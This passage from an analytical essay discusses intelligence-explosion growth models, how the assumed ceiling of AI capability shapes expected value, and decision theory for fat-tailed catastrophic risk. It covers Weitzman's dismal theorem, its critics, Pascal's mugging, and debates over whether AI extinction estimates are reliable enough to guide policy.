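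Li and colleagues prove that if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it helps with further research, however short, software quality stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every six months, which is still far faster than exponential growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, also concludes that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and emphasises the time needed to complete one round of the feedback loop.

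*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

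He estimates that the returns to research, which must exceed 1, are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

The 49% figure is even less informative about the ceiling. Tadepalli defines an explosion by whether progress keeps accelerating as technology improves without limit, and assumes that efficiency never becomes less responsive to better technology. If efficiency had any limit, however distant, no simulation would meet this definition. His result is better understood as a rough estimate of whether the feedback loop is strong enough now.

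This model also has a heavy tail, in the length of research tasks. Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.31, under which AI automates about 60% of the remaining work each time the length of task it can handle doubles. With a tail index of 0.52, the bottom of his range, that share would fall to about 30%. A heavier tail makes an explosion less likely because more of the work lies in very long tasks.

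He also compares his estimate of r for efficiency with published estimates from other fields. The table also shows how long progress would accelerate in each case if r declined steadily, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the limit were 11 OOMs away.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Distance before progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | None |
| Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.7 OOMs |
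| Computer vision | 1.26 | 2.3 OOMs |
| Language models | 1.89 | 5.2 OOMs |

The studies measure somewhat different things, and most of their ranges include 1. But even with the highest central estimate, progress begins to slow less than halfway to the limit. On this evidence, the distance to the limit is only one of the large uncertainties about how far an explosion would go.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario relied less on r. Its forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI, then how much AI would speed them up. This method in effect assumes that such systems are possible, so it mainly concerns when AI will pass certain levels. Davidson and Houlden's model gave about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* scenario. The project has since updated its dates in a November 2026 post, "Looks Like the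 Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", cited by *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### What researchers say when surveyed

Several of these numbers ultimately come from researchers' estimates. One survey asked five AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every human researcher. Their direct estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. The geometric mean rose to 14 when they separately estimated the contributions of factors such as fewer bugs and more small-scale experiments.

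Davidson and Houlden double these figures because they attribute only half of recent progress to software. The direct answers then imply that software would progress 10 times as fast, and the separate estimates imply 28 times. At a constant pace, those speeds would produce 5 and 14 years of AI progress in one year, respectively. Changing the wording of the question therefore moves the typical answer from well below the ten-year mark to well above it.

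The *AI 2027* forecasters asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. The typical answer was 40%. Combined with other assumptions, this implied that software would progress about 21 times as fast after AI took over the research. This estimate lies between the other two figures, but it depends on researchers' guesses about working under conditions none of them has experienced.

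None of these questions was about how far AI could eventually improve. A respondent might expect a twentyfold speed-up that soon runs into a limit, or a twofold speed-up that continues for a century. Surveys about dates don't measure this either. The respondent in Adamczewski's data who allowed for a wait of more than 150 years may have doubted that the milestone was possible, or only expected slow progress.

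A survey could measure the tail directly by asking for the probability that effective limits are more than 10, 20 and 30 OOMs away, whether or not anyone reaches them. Of two people who both answered 60% for 10 OOMs, one might answer 30% for 20 OOMs and the other 1%. Davidson and Houlden's range gives 60% for 10 OOMs and zero for 20 and 30.

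## When does the tail decide what it is rational to do?

Suppose a government has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that only an AI system at least a hundred times as capable as the best human could cause. It needs to know how likely it is that such a system is possible, but not whether one ten thousand times as capable is possible too, because the more capable system would do no more harm.

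If all the harm or benefit occurs once AI passes a threshold T, only P(X > T) matters. The four illustrative priors all give 10% at T = 10, so people who hold them and agree on everything else should make the same decision. At T = 100 the probabilities range from 1% to 4 × 10⁻⁷³, so the same people should make very different decisions. Two people who agree on P(X > 100) can ignore any disagreement about higher ceilings when the threshold is 100.

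The far tail matters when the stakes keep growing with capability. Suppose the value of AI is proportional to X and AI eventually reaches its ceiling. Under the Pareto prior with α = 1, cut off at a million times the human level, the expected value is 13.8. Each tenfold range of ceilings contributes the same amount, 2.3, because ceilings ten times as high are worth ten times as much and a tenth as likely. Half the expected value therefore comes from ceilings above a thousand times the human level, which have a probability of 0.1%.

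| How value depends on the ceiling X | Share of expected value from ceilings above 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All or nothing, with a threshold at 10 | 1% |
| Proportional to log X | 0.8% |
| Proportional to √X | 3% |
| Proportional to X | 50% |
| Proportional to X² | 99.9% |

If value grows as X^b, a Pareto prior without a cut-off gives a finite expected value only if b is smaller than the tail index α. The exponential prior gives a finite expected value for any b, and ceilings above 1,000 would contribute practically nothing to it in every row of the table.

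Simulations can easily miss the far tail's contribution to expected value. A thousand draws from this Pareto prior have about a 1% chance of including a ceiling above 100,000, yet such ceilings account for a sixth of the expected value when value is proportional to X. Weitzman warned that simulations of climate damage can fail in the same way.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument that a tail can dominate a decision is Weitzman's dismal theorem, which he applied to climate change. It has five steps.

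1. Let C be future consumption per person after climate damage, with today's consumption set to 1, and let Y = ln C. A catastrophe is a large negative value of Y.
2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. Its value is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Since C = e^Y, the value is e^(−ηY).
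3. If Y has a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of ever larger falls in consumption shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit grows. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore finite.
4. If people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, Y has a power-law tail, as in the earlier calculation with an unknown spread.
5. Far enough into that tail, the value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value is infinite.

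For example, if η = 2 and the spread is estimated at 1 from four observations, an extra unit is about 500 million times as valuable at Y = −20 as at Y = −10, but the probability density is only about thirty times lower.

Taken literally, the result means that society should accept almost any sacrifice today to pass one guaranteed unit of consumption to the future. Weitzman avoids this infinity by adding a minimum level of consumption, D, below which society perishes. He ties D to λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of perishing. With η = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). He values an ordinary human life at roughly a hundred times yearly consumption, which makes D about 1% of today's consumption. If civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, D is about 0.1%.

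According to the theorem, the expected value of the extra unit grows without limit as λ does, no matter how many observations people have. More data bring the answer closer to the truth for any fixed λ, but no finite amount makes it safe to ignore how bad the worst outcome would be.

The same assumptions show how much a society should pay to remove a risk entirely. If the chance of perishing is q and η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up is

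λq/(1 + λq).

With λ = 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of perishing, this is 83%, the figure Weitzman gives. With λ = 100 it is 33%.

A heavy tail in temperature is not enough to produce such results, because extreme warming can hardly affect a decision if it does little damage. In his 2011 article, Weitzman pointed out that under a standard damage formula, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. If output would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave it at 44 times today's level instead of 55 times.

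### Objections to the theorem

Nordhaus asked how a decision changes as planners consider rarer events. Suppose planners prepare for the worst earthquake in a century and ban buildings within 100 metres of a fault. If considering rarer earthquakes barely changes the distance, the tail is irrelevant. If the distance rises substantially but levels off, the tail has weak dominance. If it keeps rising, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the tail has strong dominance, and no distance is best. The dismal theorem describes strong dominance, and Nordhaus found no convincing example of it.

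Nordhaus argued in part that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is very heavy. If 1/C has a Pareto tail with index a, expected utility is finite if risk aversion, η, is below a + 1. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and his estimates of the index were mostly around 4, and about 2.4 for the worst disasters. Even with an index of 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the expected loss to be infinite, which he thought was more risk aversion than people normally show.

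This evidence is weaker than it looks because the disasters were mainly wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, and the affected countries could usually still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid. A disaster that struck every country at once could be far worse. The two economists also apply the power law to different quantities, Nordhaus to multiples of consumption and Weitzman to the logarithm of consumption, which makes Weitzman's tail so much heavier that any positive η is enough.

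Nordhaus's better objection to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad was that it implies society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 10^(−1,000,000). He also noted that the theorem leaves out policy choices. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, the damage they would do is irrelevant to choosing a defence, however much it adds to the expected loss.

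Other critics pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't justify saving everything. Once society has saved something that is sure to survive, future consumption can't fall to zero, and the value of saving more becomes finite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replied that nobody can guarantee that savings would survive a climate catastrophe. He therefore assumed that spending could change only the probabilities of different outcomes. With a standard damage formula and a temperature distribution whose density falls as 1/T², expected welfare is still infinitely negative if η is above 1.5.

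According to Millner, the economist Robert Pindyck found that if the value of an extra unit of consumption is capped, people might prefer a fat-tailed risk to a thin-tailed one, depending on the cap. This resembles the earlier reversal, in which the light-tailed priors gave modest ceilings the higher probabilities. When the worst outcomes count for only slightly more than moderately bad ones, the probability of the moderately bad ones can determine which risk people prefer.

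Millner concludes that this kind of objection, to the utility function, is the one that succeeds. He proposes a function under which zero consumption is terrible but not infinitely so, which makes the expected value finite even with fat tails. One parameter, ν, sets how terrible it is, so somebody still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be. In his example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the expected value of an extra unit by a factor of about 10⁸, while raising it further makes little difference.

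A government can't settle that by asking a sample of people either. Millner shows that total welfare can be infinitely negative even if every individual's utility has a limit, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. The sample would probably miss them. One could reasonably deny any minority that much influence, but that would be an ethical judgement about how to add up preferences.

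Extinction also changes how many people there are, which Weitzman's formula leaves out. Millner favours an alternative that counts only the welfare each person has above a fixed critical level. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 5 and the critical level is 3, the loss from extinction is 20 billion units of welfare, instead of the 50 billion it would be if all their welfare counted.

### From climate change to AI

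Both economists mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus gave "robotic enslavement" as an exotic example of a tail event. In 2009 Weitzman felt that none of the others was nearly as critical as climate change.

He compared catastrophes by how much people know about their probabilities. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids have hit the Earth. Natural selection has already acted on countless mutations, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun wild plants. By this test, the ceiling of AI capability looks more like the climate's response to greenhouse gases than like an asteroid, because there is no record of earlier ceilings.

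However, the dismal theorem assumes that losses can keep growing, and human extinction is a complete loss. If a system a hundred times as capable as the best human could cause extinction, a system a million times as capable could not cause a greater loss. A heavy-tailed prior over the ceiling therefore doesn't imply a heavy-tailed distribution of losses.

The formula for removing a risk still applies. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that AI systems have a 20% chance of passing the threshold if the ceiling allows it, and that passing it carries a 30% chance of extinction. The table shows what removing the risk would be worth if the threshold is a hundred times the human level.

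| Prior | Chance of extinction | Share of consumption worth paying, λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal on X − 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |
| Exponential on X − 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |
| Half-normal on log₁₀ X | 0.006% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 38% |

With a threshold of ten times the human level, all four priors give a 0.6% chance of extinction. Removing the risk is then worth 38% of consumption if λ = 100 and 86% if λ = 1,000, whatever the shape of the tail.

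Real policies would probably remove only part of the risk. Under the Pareto prior, with λ = 1,000 and the higher threshold, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth about 6% of consumption.

A very high ceiling might allow a far better future, which extinction would destroy. For people who count that future as part of the loss, the stakes could keep growing as the ceiling rises well beyond the threshold. If there is a limit to how good a future can be, the stakes eventually stop growing.

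Climate change is a poor guide to weighing the possible benefits of AI. Cutting emissions costs money, but stopping AI could also forgo enormous gains. Under Weitzman's utility function with η = 2, however, the heavy tail of possible wealth hardly affects the decision, because extra wealth soon adds little utility. Today's consumption has a utility of λ, and infinite consumption has a utility of only λ + 1. Even unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most about a 1% risk of perishing if λ = 100, and a 0.1% risk if λ = 1,000.

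In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction. He found that the acceptable risk depends heavily on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A society with logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, might accept a considerable risk, but one with an η of 2 or more should be much more cautious. Jones also found that longer lives could justify much larger risks than extra consumption could. For example, someone who expects 40 more years and could have 80 equally good ones would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death. That calculation leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

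*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) links AI to heavy-tailed losses more directly. In its model, a quantity such as the computing power given to an AI system varies at random. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss unless this quantity exceeds a critical value. It then jumps to a different state, and the loss depends on the size of the jump. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is closely tied to the probability of crossing the critical value, and that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

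The argument mixes two cases that behave differently. In one, the jump grows without limit as the quantity approaches the critical value from above. A huge loss then requires the quantity to land in a narrow band just past that value, and the width of the band shrinks as a power of the loss. This produces a Pareto tail even if the quantity has a light tail. But it also means that a system barely past the critical value does the most damage, which is hard to believe about AI.

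In the other case, the loss grows as the quantity moves further past the critical value, so the tail of the losses depends on the tail of the quantity. In Perrier's main example, the jump grows as the square root of the excess over the critical value. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to the excess, so an exponential tail in computing power gives an exponential tail in losses. The model is not based on data, and its Pareto tail depends on assumptions about the jump or the quantity that triggers it.

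### Pascal's mugging

Some critics think anyone who acts on a small chance of an extreme AI outcome is making a well-known mistake. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) says existential risk from AI is science fiction for now, and accuses longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, of "Pascalian fanaticism".

The accusation refers to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In Naudé's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for a wallet containing $10 and promises to come back with $1 million. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, the promise has an expected value of $100, and handing over the wallet seems rational. (Naudé puts the chance at 0.0001%, but that would make the expected value only $1.) If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can promise more.

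The mugger can win by raising his offer only if the tail of Pascal's beliefs is heavy enough. Suppose Pascal gives a probability of x^(−α) to the mugger's keeping a promise of x dollars. The promise is then worth x^(1−α) dollars, which grows with x only if α is below 1. With α = 2, a promise of $1 million is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent. With α = 1, every promise is worth $1. With α = 0.5, a promise of $1 million is worth $1,000 and a promise of $1 trillion is worth $1 million.

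This problem is hard to avoid for an agent that gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability. Such an agent might halve the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its description. But a short description can specify an enormous number. "Ten to the power of ten, with the operation repeated a million times" is only a few words longer than "a million". The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probabilities shrink. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that if the agent's utility is at least as large as some computable function that grows without limit, the expected utility of every action is undefined. This holds as long as the probabilities stay above some positive computable function, even if they don't halve with each bit.

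Physics makes the ceiling of AI capability finite, so this result does not literally apply to it. If an agent considers only ceilings up to some maximum, and the stakes at each ceiling are finite, it always gets a finite answer. But the answer could still depend mainly on the highest ceilings, as in the bottom row of the first table.

Naudé mentions two common remedies, limiting utility and ignoring very small probabilities. A limit works against any mugger, since beyond some point a bigger promise adds almost no utility. Ignoring small probabilities is more awkward, because someone who ignores every risk below one in 100,000 would ignore a one-in-a-million risk each day, even though it adds up to about one in 2,700 over a year. Weitzman also objected to treating probabilities as exactly zero just because they are small and imprecise.

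Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different answer in 2011. He argued that people should not take an estimate of enormous value literally, even if it is unbiased, but should combine it with a prior. Suppose the prior over an action's value is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value at V, with a standard error as large as V itself. The adjusted estimate is

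V/(1 + V²).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes 0.001. Past a certain point, the mugger only makes the action look less valuable by raising his offer, because the more extravagant claim is so unreliable that it barely moves the prior.

The calculation depends on a light-tailed prior. Under a Pareto prior with α = 1 and the same error, an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 9 and an estimate of a million becomes about 16. The discount is still severe, but a larger estimate now always raises the adjusted estimate a little. Karnofsky's advice to combine estimates with a prior is sound in both cases, but it can't be used to show that extreme ceilings deserve little weight, because the size of the discount depends on the disputed tail.

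Many people who worry about AI reply that their case is nothing like the mugging, because the probability is not tiny. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. People insure their houses against less likely events. The AI case also has no mugger who can raise the stakes whenever someone doubts him.

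The reply works well for modest thresholds. If a system three times as capable as the best human could cause a disaster, the chance in the earlier illustration is at least 2% under both the half-normal and the Pareto prior. If the disaster requires a system a hundred times as capable, comparing the risk to Pascal's mugging is fair under the exponential prior but not under the Pareto prior. Calling AI risk Pascalian therefore assumes either a high threshold and a light tail, or great confidence that AI won't reach the threshold or that disaster won't follow if it does.

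### Are the probabilities reliable enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed treating AI as a normal technology, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar cases, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and past impacts. For AI, there is no suitable reference class or accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think looks more precise than it is when expressed as a number.

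A forecaster's track record is of limited help, because rare events provide little evidence about who is right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of them happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 2.7 to one, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred. Accuracy on ordinary political questions doesn't settle who is right either, since someone can be good at those and still misjudge extreme risks.

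This is a strong objection to treating any single figure as a measurement, but it applies to low figures as much as to high ones. A government that does nothing because the probability is unreliable is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost of prevention. Weitzman went further, arguing that, other things being equal, people should worry more about a catastrophe when its probabilities are vaguer, because uncertainty about the probabilities fattens the tail. That conclusion depends on his assumptions about losses and priors, but it shows why a lack of good data can't justify a probability of zero.

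Millner notes that expected utility may be the wrong tool when nobody knows the probabilities. Under some alternative rules, the decision-maker considers a range of probabilities and gives extra weight to the worse ones. Under the most cautious of these rules, they judge each policy by the least favourable probability in the range. For AI, such a rule would favour expensive precautions whenever the range included a heavy-tailed prior, even if most of the evidence pointed to a light one. It could also favour rapid development if the range included a high chance of some other catastrophe that AI could prevent. The choice of range then matters as much as the choice of prior does under expected utility.

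Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preferring policies that help under a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Cheap precautions often meet this standard. With λ = 1,000 and η = 2, a policy that costs 0.1% of consumption is worthwhile if it removes a risk of one in a million, so both heavy-tailed priors in the extinction table would justify such a policy if it removed the whole risk. A policy that costs 10% of consumption has to remove a risk of about one in 9,000. The Pareto prior gives a risk of about one in 1,700 and would justify this policy, but the lognormal type gives about one in 17,000 and would not.
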